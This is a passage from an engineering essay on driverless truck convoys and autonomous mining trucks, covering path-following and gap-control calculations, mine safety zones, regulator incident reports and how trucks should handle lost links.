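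Some engineers have proposed the opposite division of labour, in which the truck drives and the soldier aboard looks out for the enemy. Burnett, in *Robot-Assisted Convoys a Rolling Reality*, describes a US Air Force prototype that used a cable running from the follower to the leader's tow hitch, which spooled out as the leader moved. A robotic unit drove the follower while the person inside watched for threats. But a soldier can turn away from the driving only if the truck can drive unsupervised for at least a few seconds, which means Level 3 or higher on SAE's scale. The one-soldier convoy that RAND considered ready in 2020 depended on constant supervision, so the soldier in the cab could not reliably be both backup driver and lookout.

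Army Times reports that automated trucks could make more trips because they don't need sleep, and Henry hopes soldiers can rest on the way. But a soldier who must monitor the truck can't rest. The 38 percent productivity gain comes from using fewer people for the same trip, and more cargo moves only if the soldiers who stay behind drive other trucks.

Some of the work shifts to the lead truck's crew, who have to look after the following trucks as well as choose the route. The convoy commander may have fewer people to direct. RAND's researchers expected the Army to need more senior drivers and fewer beginners, but it is unclear where the senior drivers would then get their experience.

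RAND's recommendation is sound for roads with civilian traffic, where a truck that stops or makes an error endangers other people and the soldiers face little danger. It is weakest on the dangerous stretches that led the Army to want driverless trucks. An early Army briefing on the Leader-Follower kit proposed using the empty trucks "through combat/high threat areas", and a convoy could let its follower drivers off at the last safe stop before such a stretch. The trucks would first need a good record on similar roads, because getting stuck does the most harm there.

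### How the advice has aged

RAND's researchers thought that follower trucks with no one aboard might be ready for highways in 2019 at the earliest. When the study came out in February 2020, its press release said they were still several years away. The researchers called the one-soldier option ready for the Army to adapt and use, but by December 2026 no American truck company used either option in its normal work.

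The prediction that full automation would take much longer than leader-follower convoys was wrong for highways. Commercial trucks with no lead truck and nobody in the cab began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025, before any army had issued follower trucks for regular use. The prediction has been correct so far for rough roads and roads under attack.

Luber and Navas wrote in 2025 that the Army's earlier prototypes had proved unmanned convoys could work, and that buying commercial kits was the natural next step. But a working prototype doesn't show how often a truck needs help, and the Army has not published that number.

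Armies did put people in the following trucks, but only as a precaution during trials. Neither the Kuwait runs nor the Australian trial tested what RAND recommended, a working convoy with half the crew in each follower. Nobody has shown in regular service whether a lone soldier stays alert after six hours, or how a unit fights with fewer lookouts. An army that wants to use the one-soldier stage now should set a condition for ending it, such as the trucks reaching a minimum distance between takeovers on a given type of road. Otherwise the stage could easily become permanent.

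### How a truck follows another

All the options short of full automation depend on trucks that repeat the leader's path. In the usual design, the lead truck records its satellite position at regular intervals and radios these points to the trucks behind. Each follower compares its own position with the points and steers along the trail they form, using radar and lidar to keep its distance and avoid obstacles. If the satellite signal disappears, a truck that cannot locate itself another way must stop or hand over to a driver. Radar and lidar also make the convoy easier to detect, and Perry adds that the jammers convoys carry against radio-controlled bombs can accidentally disable the trucks.

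Robotic Research, which built the kits for the Army's Leader-Follower trial, used several sources of position instead of one. According to Breaking Defense, its system works like this:

1. As a soldier drives the lead truck, its cameras, radar and lidar pick out solid, distinctive objects along the road, such as a telephone pole, a rock or a pothole, and measure where the truck passes each one.
2. The lead truck sends these landmarks to the followers.
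3. Each follower estimates its position between landmarks with an inertial navigation system, which adds up readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers. It also uses satellite positions when they are available.
4. At the next landmark, the follower measures its distance and corrects its position. If the leader passed 1.9 metres to the left of a pole and the follower is 1.8 metres from it, the follower has drifted 10 centimetres to the right and steers back.
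5. If the landmark has gone, the follower carries on with inertial navigation until the next one.

Alberto Lacaze, the company's president, said that the inertial system's average error was 10 centimetres after 100 metres, and that one landmark per mile would be enough in most areas. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the error keeps growing at that rate, it reaches 1.6 metres after a mile. A truck 2.5 metres wide in a lane 3.6 metres wide has 55 centimetres to spare on each side, so it would need a landmark about every 500 metres. Ordinary roads have enough poles and kerbs for this, but open desert may not. The system also has to avoid solid objects without stopping for every patch of tall grass or cloud of dust, which is harder for computers than for people.

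A following truck can also track the truck ahead with a camera that pans, tilts and zooms. The software judges distance from how large the leader appears in the picture and uses this to reconstruct the leader's path. According to Perry, the system needs no satellite signal or radio link, emits nothing an enemy could detect, costs much less and can follow any vehicle the operator picks, even one without special equipment. But the camera must keep the truck ahead in view almost all the time. Dust, smoke, a bend or a hard jolt on a rough road can make the follower lose the leader or go off course.

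Once the follower has a trail, it has to turn it into steering. Kumar, Li and Darbha (2026), in *Course-Referenced Lateral Control of Trail-Following Convoys*, set out a typical method. The software fits a smooth curve through the recorded points. It then adds up four terms:

steering angle = curve term − a × sideways error − b × heading error − c × rate of change of the heading error

The curve term turns the wheels by the amount the bend ahead requires, before any error has appeared. The other terms correct any error that remains. The constants a, b and c set how strongly the truck reacts. The truck wanders if they are too small and swerves if they are too large.

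### Keeping the gap

Speed is a separate problem from steering. The most common rule makes the gap grow with speed:

gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

With a standstill distance of 5 metres and a time gap of 1 second, the trucks should be 16 metres apart at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second). The Army's manual for truck drivers suggests a gap in yards of twice the speed in miles per hour, though the convoy commander may change the multiplier. At 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), the suggested gap is 50 yards (46 metres). This rule is equivalent to a time gap of 4.1 seconds with no standstill distance.

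The gap has to be long enough to stop small errors from growing. If the lead truck slows briefly, the second reacts a little late and brakes slightly harder, the third brakes harder still, and trucks near the back may stop or collide. The same accordion effect occurs on busy highways. Engineers call a convoy string stable if errors don't grow as they pass from truck to truck. Cheung and colleagues note that a convoy can be string stable without radio contact between the trucks if the gaps depend on speed, but that it needs some radio contact if the gaps are fixed.

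For trucks that track only the one ahead, the minimum time gap follows from the control lag, the time a truck takes to respond to a command to speed up or slow down. Suppose each follower's software asks for this acceleration:

requested acceleration = (difference in speed + λ × gap error) / h

Here h is the time gap and λ sets how quickly the truck corrects an error in its gap. The truck delivers the acceleration with a lag τ. If the truck ahead speeds up and slows down regularly, ω is the frequency of the change in radians per second. The next truck's change is no larger at any frequency if this holds for every ω:

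(λ − τω²)² + (1 − 2τ/h)ω² ≥ 0

The first term is never negative, but it is zero when ω² = λ/τ. At that frequency only the second term remains, and it is negative unless h is at least 2τ. The time gap must therefore be at least twice the lag, whatever value of λ the engineers choose.

With a lag of 0.5 seconds, the minimum time gap is 1 second. The table shows what happens with shorter and longer gaps when λ is 0.5 and the leader's speed rises and falls about once every six seconds. Every row except the last includes the 5-metre standstill distance.

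| Time gap | Gap at 40 km/h | Size of the change at each truck, compared with the one ahead | Size at the tenth follower, compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 12 m | 111% | 290% |
| 1.0 s | 16 m | 100% | 100% |
| 2.0 s | 27 m | 62% | under 1% |
| 4.1 s (Army manual) | 46 m | 30% | negligible |

With a 0.6-second gap between trucks, a change of 2 km/h in the leader's speed grows to nearly 6 km/h at the tenth follower. With the Army's longer gap, the change smooths out within a few trucks. Heavy trucks may need the longer gap because their brakes can be slow. US mine inspectors allow the slowest mining trucks 2.5 seconds to respond. If a loaded supply truck took that long, the minimum time gap would be 5 seconds, more than the manual's rule gives.

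A string-stable gap can still be too short to be safe. At 40 km/h a truck needs at least 32 metres to stop on a good surface. If a bomb stops the truck ahead instantly, a follower 16 metres behind will hit it. The manual's 46-metre gap is enough on a dry road but not on a slippery one, where stopping takes 53 metres.

### Why sideways errors build up

Longer gaps between vehicles do not help with steering. In November 2026, Kumar and colleagues showed that sideways errors build up in any convoy whose vehicles follow only the one ahead, unless the road ends on the same line and in the same direction as it began. They compared each vehicle with the one ahead at the same place on the road rather than at the same moment, which removed the time between them from the calculation.

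A follower copies the trail it is given, mistakes included. If the truck ahead drove 10 centimetres too far to the left, the follower aims for the same line and adds a small error of its own. Careful tuning can prevent each truck from enlarging the error it copies, but the new errors still add up.

The remedy is for each follower to steer along a blend of two trails, the leader's and that of the vehicle directly ahead. Let α be the weight on the vehicle ahead, between 0 and 1, and let Q be the largest factor by which a follower magnifies any wobble in the path it tracks. The errors stay bounded however long the convoy is if

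α × Q < 1

With equal weights, α is 0.5, so a follower can magnify some wobbles slightly without trouble. For the tested design, the product was at most 0.67. On a steady curve, if each vehicle adds an error of d, the total error beyond the leader's own can't exceed d/(1 − α), or 2d with equal weights. There is no such limit when α = 1.

In a simulation, a leader and ten followers drove at 90 km/h through a lane change and two long bends. The leader strayed at most 7.4 centimetres from the intended path. With blended trails, the largest error rose to 18.8 centimetres and levelled off from about the fifth vehicle. When each vehicle followed only the one ahead, the error grew by about 7 centimetres per vehicle and reached 86 centimetres at the tenth follower, enough to put a truck with 55 centimetres to spare well over the line.

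A second simulation covered snow, with softer tyre grip and heavier loads. Even with blended trails, the last vehicle ran 16 centimetres wide throughout each bend, because its software used the steering response of an empty car on a dry road. The researchers added a correction that adjusts the curve term while the car is in a bend, and it removed this offset by the second bend. When each vehicle followed only the one ahead, the correction cut the last vehicle's offset from 32 centimetres to under 1, but that vehicle's largest error fell only from 85 to 76 centimetres, because the errors each vehicle made on entering a bend still added up.

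The simulations used 1.9-tonne cars at constant speed, with no errors in the position data, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on real vehicles. A PLS truck carries about 16 tons, so its steering probably changes much more between empty and full, and correcting for load should matter more. The basic result doesn't depend on the type of vehicle, however, because any follower that copies a displaced trail is displaced too.

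This is a serious drawback for camera following. A truck that only tracks the one ahead by camera has no access to the leader's trail, so errors accumulate in the system that is hardest to jam. The landmark method avoids the problem because every follower receives the leader's record. Shorter groups also limit the error. At the rate in the simulation, the fourth follower would be less than half as far off as the tenth, which is a practical argument for the Army's present limit of four followers.

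### Freight platoons and military convoys

Much of the engineering comes from freight platooning, in which commercial trucks drive close together to reduce air resistance. Cheung and colleagues cite estimates that this saves 8 to 12 percent of fuel, depending on the distance between trucks. Juling notes that in most platooning schemes a driver is still aboard. The trucks can run close together because they exchange data by radio, which lets a following truck begin to brake at almost the same moment as the one ahead.

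A convoy under threat spreads its trucks out. If attackers can cover 300 metres of road and each truck is 10 metres long, about twelve trucks are in range at once with 15-metre gaps. With 100-metre gaps, which are within the usual 80 to 200 metres for an open column, two or three are. Wide gaps also limit how many trucks one bomb can damage and leave room to stop. But the convoy loses most of the fuel saving from close following and takes up much more road. A march unit of 25 vehicles at 100-metre gaps is more than two and a half kilometres long.

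The software must therefore let the commander change the spacing during the trip. The requirements that Cheung and colleagues drew from Army manuals include adjustable gaps, an adjustable overall speed and a limit on how fast a truck that has fallen behind may drive to catch up. The manuals also call for speeding up through an ambush. Changing the gap takes time. If ten followers each open their gap by 100 metres, the last one must fall another kilometre behind the leader. If it drives 10 km/h slower than the leader, this takes six minutes, so the order has to come well before the danger. The U.S. Marine Corps training handout *Motorized Convoy Operations* says convoys should be "both agile and unpredictable", which is hard to achieve with empty trucks that repeat a route recorded earlier.

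Spacing also limits how many trucks one crew can look after. At 100-metre gaps, the last of nine followers is about a kilometre behind the crew and often out of sight, while the last of four is about 440 metres behind. Bernard Theisen, the Army engineer, told GPS World that every fourth or fifth truck in a military convoy may carry a mounted gun. One crewed truck for every four uncrewed ones would keep that pattern, so the same soldiers could lead the trucks and defend them.

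## Keeping people out of the path of driverless trucks

A convoy truck may meet anyone on the road, so it has to rely mainly on its own sensors to avoid a collision, whereas a mine can organise its traffic so that the trucks rarely meet anyone unexpectedly. Most of the serious incidents on record at driverless mines began when the software's map did not match the road or when a driver misjudged what a truck would do.

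### The zone and its gates

Trucks at a driverless mine may drive themselves only inside an area called the autonomous operating zone. Earth banks and signs mark its edge, boom gates close its entrances, and only people with the right training and permission may enter. People still go in every day to inspect the workings, repair machines, maintain the roads and change shifts on the excavators, according to *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines from the New South Wales Resources Regulator.

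Vehicles that enter the area where driverless trucks operate carry a positioning unit and a screen. Once the driver logs on, the control system tracks the vehicle's position and sets an avoidance boundary around it. A vehicle without a unit needs an escort that has one. On Caterpillar's system, everyone who enters also carries a device that can stop all the driverless machines in the area, according to the company's *Safely boosting your bottom line*.

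Gates are easier to get past than they look. For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held a workshop where eight or nine people from the industry listed what could go wrong at a typical driverless mine. A driver could follow another vehicle through the gate, staff could override it, or someone could drive in through a gap in the perimeter. The people in the vehicle might not realize they were in the driverless zone, and the control system would not register that they were there.

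### The map and the reserved road

The trucks follow a digital map. A surveyor records the roads and the windrows, the banks of earth along their edges, and a control-room specialist called a builder turns the survey into lanes, intersections and dumping areas. The excavator operator then marks on a screen where each truck should stop to be loaded. If both the surveyor and the truck's sensors miss a windrow, the truck could drive through it and over an edge. An incorrect boundary can also put people in danger. In May 2018 a driverless drill in Western Australia crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because someone had entered the new boundary incorrectly. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from a crewed drill.

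The control system permits each truck to drive only a limited stretch of road ahead, called its permission line. The truck requests more road as it moves, and if the system refuses, the truck stops at the end of the stretch it has. The line must be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance, which at 40 km/h is 32 metres in the best conditions and 137 metres on a slippery 10 percent downhill. A longer line is safer but holds up more traffic. At that speed, a truck with a 137-metre line reserves an intersection 12 seconds before it arrives, compared with three seconds for a 32-metre line.

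Crewed vehicles usually have no road reserved for them. They follow the mine's traffic rules, and the driverless trucks brake for the avoidance boundary around each one. Some newer mines mix crewed and driverless haul trucks, and one operator said its system treats the crewed trucks as if they were driverless. At a new Australian coal mine, driverless trucks carry waste rock and crewed trucks carry coal. The two groups use different excavators and dumps but share the main haul roads.

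The screen in each cab shows the trucks and their permission lines, so a driver can see that a truck is about to turn, but people don't always use it as intended. Hassall and colleagues' participants said that drivers waiting at an intersection sometimes have to guess whether to go when a permission line has almost reached them. Some drivers take a different path through a corner to avoid making a truck stop, because someone then has to get it going again. Others follow the wheel tracks on the ground, although the truck may take another route on its next trip.

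### Approaching a truck on foot

A person on foot has no avoidance boundary. Hassall and colleagues describe how a worker should reach a truck that has stopped on the road:

1. The worker waits until the truck is stationary and parks a logged-on vehicle nearby.
2. The worker uses the vehicle's screen to lock the area, which bars driverless trucks from moving in it.
3. The worker shuts down the truck's engine remotely and checks the lights on its front, which confirm that the engine is off and the brakes are on.
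4. The worker gets out with a portable stop device, or with a colleague keeping watch.
5. The vehicle stays until everyone is back inside.

Details vary between manufacturers, and a truck on a slope needs a separate risk assessment because it could roll. The edge of the locked area is shown only on the screen, so a person who has left the vehicle can wander out of the area. The participants suggested marking the edge on the ground with a laser, or giving each person their own boundary.

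Workers must also know why a truck has stopped. In December 2019, two trucks in Western Australia had stopped after a communications fault and were staying still partly because of the boundaries around nearby light vehicles. When someone deactivated those vehicles, the trucks started operating again. One moved as a worker was getting into the cab, and the other as a second worker was about to climb aboard.

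### Detection as the last layer

Sensors on the truck scan for obstacles that aren't recorded in the control system, such as a fallen rock or a vehicle that never logged on. They are the last layer of protection because they find an obstacle only when it is already in front of the truck.

The trucks' detection systems also have gaps. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) drew on visits to ten mines in four countries for *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a study for the US mine safety research agency NIOSH. They were told that detection did not work well in reverse and that trucks had backed into things. Haul trucks reverse at the excavator and at the dump, where bulldozers and other clean-up machines work, so the mine has to keep people out from behind the trucks by other means.

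When a truck stops for an object, the controller asks someone nearby to check, then clears the alarm remotely. After many false alarms, people may check less carefully. The controller can also restart the wrong truck, and a restarted truck travels some distance before its detection works fully again.

A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales on 27 May 2019 shows how little protection remains when no system detects other machines. Three bulldozers were pushing rock largely by themselves, with no collision-avoidance system in operation. Only a written rule kept crewed machines out of the lanes in use. An excavator operator who was clearing loose rock strayed into one of those lanes, and a bulldozer reversed into the excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds. The trainee supervising the three bulldozers from a remote station was busy with a fault on another of them. The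 excavator operator was unhurt.

### The water cart collision of 2014

The best-known accident involving a driverless mine truck happened on a night shift on 16 August 2014. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the site as Jimblebar, an iron ore mine that BHP runs in Western Australia. The state regulator, WorkSafe Western Australia, described the accident in Significant Incident Report 226, *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*.

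A controller directed a truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked them on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not know the truck would turn, realised too late and tried to swerve. The truck detected the cart in its path but was doing about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

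The first failure was that staff released the loop for use in the software without marking it on the road or telling the people who drove there. WorkSafe Western Australia lists this among the direct causes and blames inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads. The second safeguard, a screen in the cart, could show the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going and had no reason to expect a turn where there was no visible intersection.

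The truck then detected the cart too late to stop in time. By the earlier figures, a truck at 40 km/h needs at least 32 metres and nearly five seconds to stop. If the cart was approaching at a constant 40 km/h, it would have travelled another 53 metres in that time, so the truck would have had to start reacting when the two were 85 metres apart. WorkSafe Western Australia gives neither the cart's speed nor the distance at which the truck detected it.

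The change most likely to have prevented the collision is for the control system to keep trucks off a new road until someone there confirms that the signs are up and every crew has been told. A lower speed limit would have helped, since a truck doing 20 km/h can stop in about 11 metres, but the cart could still have driven into it. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice published the year after the collision by the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends that mines formally approve such changes before making them and test the system afterwards. It also suggests separate roads for light vehicles, which would prevent many encounters with trucks.

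### What 53 incident summaries show

The accident in Report 226 is a common type. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed the short summaries that Western Australia's regulator published of incidents between January 2010 and May 2021. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues later reviewed them too, in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper. Fifty-three of the incidents involved driverless haul trucks. In 18 of these, the largest group, a crewed vehicle crossed a truck's permission line and the truck braked. Seven of the 18 ended in a collision. In another ten of the 53, trucks lost traction on wet roads.

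The summaries cover only what mines reported, and many are just a few sentences long. They are good evidence of how things go wrong, but they can't reliably show how often. Mining companies' own figures show far fewer collisions and near misses at driverless sites than at crewed ones.

Several of the crossings involved the in-cab screen, which was meant to prevent them:

| Date | What the driver did | Result |
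|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Looked down at a screen between the front seats while approaching an intersection | Stopped about 4 metres apart |
| January 2015 | Could not find the truck's permission line and zoomed out to look for it | Stopped 5 to 10 metres apart |
| March 2016 | Saw the truck on the screen and judged that there was room to manoeuvre a water cart | Collision |
| June 2019 | Misread the truck's position on the screen while a lighting tower shone into the cab | Stopped 3 metres apart |

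All four drivers had the information or were looking for it. Checking the screen means looking away from the road where they most need to watch it, and they have to match a moving diagram to what is outside. A larger screen near the windscreen would help, and so would a spoken warning that a truck is about to turn across the driver's path. Better still, the mine can remove the intersection. The intersection in the December 2014 incident was a Y-junction that did not follow the mine's own traffic plan, and workers were already rebuilding it as a T-junction.

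Mines recorded many smaller incidents that never reached the regulator. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022), by Pascoe and two colleagues at Curtin University, examined 998 incidents with crewed and driverless trucks at one Western Australian mine, and clean-up machines were involved in the most. The software can move the trucks' lanes from one side of an excavator to the other, and bulldozer drivers who weren't watching the screen were surprised by approaching trucks. Trucks also entered areas that people thought they had closed, because a worker had forgotten to press the lock button or hadn't pressed it properly.

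### Drivers who expect the truck to stop

In January 2018 a driverless truck slowed to turn right at an intersection with its permission line showing. A light vehicle coming from the opposite direction failed to give way and passed less than 10 metres from the truck, which had braked. The driver didn't report the incident, and the mine found out from the truck's recordings.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick doubt that anyone could miss a haul truck at that distance. They think the driver more likely trusted the truck to stop and went ahead on purpose. A summary can't show what the driver was thinking, but such a habit is plausible. A driverless truck gives way every time, so a driver who has cut in front of one without consequences has learned that it works. Few people would try it with a 200-tonne truck driven by a human. Hassall and colleagues' participants also described people parking in a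 truck's path because they expected the system to hold it back.

The truck can't always stop in the distance a driver has come to expect. Suppose a car stalls in an intersection 40 metres in front of a truck doing 40 km/h. The truck stops with 8 metres to spare on a good level surface, but on the slippery road from the earlier table it hits the car at about 22 km/h.

Telling drivers to be careful is a weak way to stop them from driving into the path of driverless trucks when they seem to get away with it. The trucks' recordings are more useful because they capture every time a vehicle makes a truck brake, whether or not anyone reports it. A mine could review them each week to find the drivers who do this repeatedly and the intersections where it is common.

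### Wet roads

Loss of traction accounted for 27 percent of the driverless truck incidents in the Curtin study. Rain caused some of the slides in the regulator's summaries, and the mine's water carts caused others. In July 2017 an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels slipped. It slowed to 9 km/h within its lane, then crossed the edge of its programmed path. This triggered emergency braking, and the truck slid into the windrow. The slide took nine seconds. Investigators thought the ramp had too much water on it and found that the truck had worked as designed. In May 2018 another truck slid from a wet stretch of ramp onto a dry one, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side.

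The most publicised case was again at Jimblebar. At about 11 p.m. on 16 March 2019, after heavy rain, an empty driverless truck lost its grip, left its lane and hit a loaded one. The trucks were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h, according to the MINING.COM report *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. Nobody was working nearby. In February 2020 a truck ran into the back of another on a ramp after rain. All the vehicles in both collisions were driverless, but a light vehicle with people in it could have been in the same place.

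Human drivers also slide, and the summaries don't show whether they do so more or less often than driverless trucks. But human drivers notice when rain starts and warn each other over the radio. A driverless truck may react only when its wheels slip, unless someone has already told the control system to slow the trucks in that area. Emergency braking can make a slide worse, because a tyre that is using all its grip to brake has none left for steering. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues question whether braking hard was the best response in these cases. Sudden stops for harmless objects also cause slides, and at the mine in the Curtin study, the trucks' sensors could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle.

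The stopping formula suggests that a truck that can stop within 32 metres from 40 km/h on a good surface would have to slow to about 30 km/h to stop in the same distance on the slippery level road, and to about 18 km/h on the same road going 10 percent downhill. A mine could enter these limits in advance for each ramp and apply them all at once when it rains, or wherever a water cart has just sprayed. This would be more reliable than depending on a busy controller to remember.

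### The control room

Controllers direct the trucks, deal with alarms, let people into the zone and answer the radio. They can't see the road, so they depend on people in the pit to describe it. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), Pascoe's doctoral thesis at Curtin, quotes a controller who said that each controller looked after 25 trucks on average, with one builder to support them. The controller said that 40 drivers at a crewed mine could think for themselves, and described the new job as "constant just churn; it doesn't stop; it's relentless".

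If each truck needed attention once every two hours, a controller with 25 trucks would have a truck to deal with about every five minutes, not counting calls from the pit. Those calls overlap, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched one controller get a second radio request while still working through several screens for the first. The caller had to repeat it. Requests to enter the zone also interrupt builders, whose map work needs concentration. An interruption at the wrong moment could easily produce a map error like the one with the driverless drill.

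Chirgwin, a researcher who observed several control rooms, found controllers working beyond their 12-hour shifts and sometimes going six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, because nobody could take over for them. They also had to write reports on events that the software had already recorded. Mines have trouble recruiting and keeping controllers, and the shortage adds to the workload that makes people leave.

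Saving money is a weak reason to staff a control room with so few people. By Chimbwanda and colleagues' figures, automation saves about 3.7 people per truck. If it takes 4.5 people to fill a control-room post around the clock, a second controller for every 25 trucks adds back 0.18 of a person per truck, about 5 percent of that saving. The number of trained people is a harder limit than money, so a mine needs to start training controllers well before the trucks arrive.

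Other jobs change too. Pascoe et al. (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine and found that truck driving had fallen sharply. People now built the virtual model of the mine, checked and cleared objects that had stopped a truck, and called trucks in to load. They had also devised their own ways of handling situations the system's designers had not planned for. These fixes may keep production going, but a mine should know about them, because one is cutting corners to avoid stopping a truck. MINE, a trade magazine, cites an Australian skills body's projection that the number of truck drivers, welders and flame cutters will fall by more than 10 percent by 2028.

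A mine in Chile interviewed more than 200 employees for its new driverless operation and chose 80. It assessed their trust in automation, interest in the technology and willingness to retrain, then gave those it chose long simulator training. The January 2018 incident suggests that trust in automation can be a drawback as well as an advantage. The Australian coal mine with the mixed fleet said its biggest challenge was training everyone on site, including the excavator operators.

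### Ports, quarries and warehouse yards

An underground mine is easier to close off than an open pit because its tunnels have few entrances. Electronic barriers block the entrances, and in an emergency a person can stop the driverless loader by breaking a barrier's connection, according to the Holmes Safety Association's slides *Autonomous Vehicles in Mining* (2023). Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these loaders, and credit this partly to keeping everyone else out. Operators must still know where people are, and some have started machines in a closed area while someone was at another rock face inside it.

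Many automated ports separate traffic in a similar way. Driverless carriers work between the quay and the container stacks, outside trucks collect their containers from the far side of the stacks, and the stacking cranes move containers between the two sides. Felixstowe runs driverless trucks in mixed traffic, so it can't rely on this separation and depends more on the trucks' sensors.

Quarries can use the mine method, and the Western Australian code covers them, but they have fewer trucks to spread the cost of a control room over. Customers' lorries may also come in to collect stone, and the simplest arrangement is to keep them at a stockpile outside the driverless zone. Warehouse yards are harder to close because drivers from many companies arrive every day, get out to open doors and connect trailers, and have no training in the site's system. A yard can make up for this by keeping its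 driverless trucks slow. At 10 km/h on a good surface, a truck stops in about 4 metres, so its sensors need only a short range. A mine would lose too much output at that speed.

### What an army base can copy

An army base has gates, guards and a commander who can give orders to most of the people inside. It could run driverless trucks between a depot and a railhead much as it runs firing ranges, where units book the ground, check in by radio and stay out until the range is clear. The trucks would need a closed road, set hours, logged-on vehicles and a small control room. The base should also copy the rule that nobody opens a route in the software until someone has checked it on the ground, and the procedure for locking an area before walking up to a truck. Soldiers would have to unlearn some habits. In Army vehicle parks, a soldier called a ground guide often walks in front of a truck to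 direct its driver, but nobody should be there when the cab is empty.

The mine method doesn't suit most base roads. Recruits arrive every few weeks and move around on foot, often in groups, and families, contractors and delivery drivers use the same streets. The base can't put a positioning unit in every visitor's car or on every pedestrian. Without the units there are no avoidance boundaries, so the trucks must rely mainly on detecting people and vehicles, as on a public road, although low speed limits would make detection easier.

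The Army's trial at Fort Benning takes this approach and keeps its vehicles out of the base's closed areas, even though mine-style control would be easiest there. This caution is reasonable because a collision next to ammunition could be far worse than one outside an office. A fenced storage depot without explosives would be a better place to try mine-style control.

Even there, the method suits peacetime best, because every vehicle must continuously broadcast its position, and near a front line an enemy could use those signals to find the trucks.

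## Planning for lost links, jamming and stopped trucks

The way mines keep people safe works only while every vehicle can report its position and receive instructions. Radio coverage can fail, a pit wall can block satellite signals and mud can cover a camera, so someone has to decide in advance what the truck will do when this happens. It can stop, carry on alone, go back the way it came or hand over to a remote driver. Mines almost always make their trucks stop, which is the right choice for a mine, although some of the most alarming incidents happened when the trucks started again. Stopping may be too dangerous for a convoy under attack.

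### What a truck can do when something fails

The options depend on what the truck has lost:

| Lost | Stop | Carry on alone | Go back | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Possible | Possible if the truck can avoid obstacles itself | Possible along a recorded track | Only over a second link |
| Position | Possible | For a short distance | For a short distance | Possible, steering by camera |
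| Forward sensors | Possible | Unsafe | Unsafe without good rear sensors | Only if a camera still works |

When a mine truck loses its link, stopping makes sense because the truck can no longer be warned that a grader has pulled out ahead, and the mine loses only a few loads. Engineers still have to choose how long a truck may drive without a signal. If a truck at 40 km/h waits five seconds before braking, it travels 56 metres and then needs at least 32 more to stop. On a slippery 10 percent downhill, the total is 193 metres. A shorter wait reduces that distance, but more brief dropouts will stop the truck.

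Carrying on alone makes more sense in a war zone, where jamming may last for hours, but the truck then has to work out its own position. Bernard Theisen, the Army robotics engineer, told GPS World that his centre assumes it will have no satellite positions, because the enemy may jam or fake the signals and American jammers sometimes block them too. Most of its systems therefore use a navigation box that combines satellite receivers with motion sensors, wheel-speed sensors and a digital compass. Robotic Research claimed that its inertial system drifts about a metre per kilometre. At that rate, a truck doing 56 km/h would stray out of its lane after about 35 seconds unless it found a landmark first. A road that engineers have cleared of mines leaves even less room for error, and Alberto Lacaze of Robotic Research wanted every following truck to stay within one tyre width of the leader's tracks.

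When a hill or building blocks a vehicle's link, going back helps because the signal worked a little way behind. A small supply robot can do this easily. It suits a mine truck poorly, because the truck's obstacle detection works badly in reverse and another truck may be close behind. In war, a robot that returns all the way to its crew can lead an enemy drone to their shelter, so it is safer for the robot to go back only to the last place with a signal and wait there under cover.

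A remote driver can handle unusual situations that the software can't, but only slowly. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine bomb-disposal technician, describes in Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* how he took nearly forty minutes to move a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit. If the picture arrives half a second late, a truck travelling at 40 km/h has already moved another 5.6 metres. Remote driving is therefore better for moving a stopped truck than for taking control of a fast one.

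### Three mines where trucks moved after an outage

The most detailed account of a dangerous restart is *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, then Western Australia's mines regulator. It almost certainly describes the near miss of December 2019, in which two trucks drove off as workers went to board them. A trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed, and two driverless trucks had stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost their links and couldn't restart, so they sent two operators to drive them away by hand.

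The trucks still had their links but had stopped because crewed vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the control system was keeping an avoidance boundary around each of those vehicles. Staff then gave instructions to deactivate the crewed vehicles. When someone switched off the last one, its boundary vanished and the trucks resumed their previous orders. Each truck sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab of one truck and took control, and the other jumped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

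The trucks were in "exception mode", in which they wait for a problem to clear, rather than "suspended". Lights on each truck showed its mode, but the operators didn't check them. DMIRS added that earlier network trouble may have made people less alert. It also found that the trucks did not detect someone about to board, and that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls. Overrides have caused concern on Rio Tinto's driverless railway too. After two trains collided in May 2024, the company suspended its "on-site override" procedure while it investigated, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024).

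In August 2023, a driverless truck damaged an excavator at Goonyella, a Queensland coal mine, after a lost communications link came back. The truck had been in position to back up to the excavator when the link failed. The excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning, the link came back and the truck began to reverse. The operator could not swing the boom away in time, and the truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the digging arm, according to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023). Nobody was hurt.

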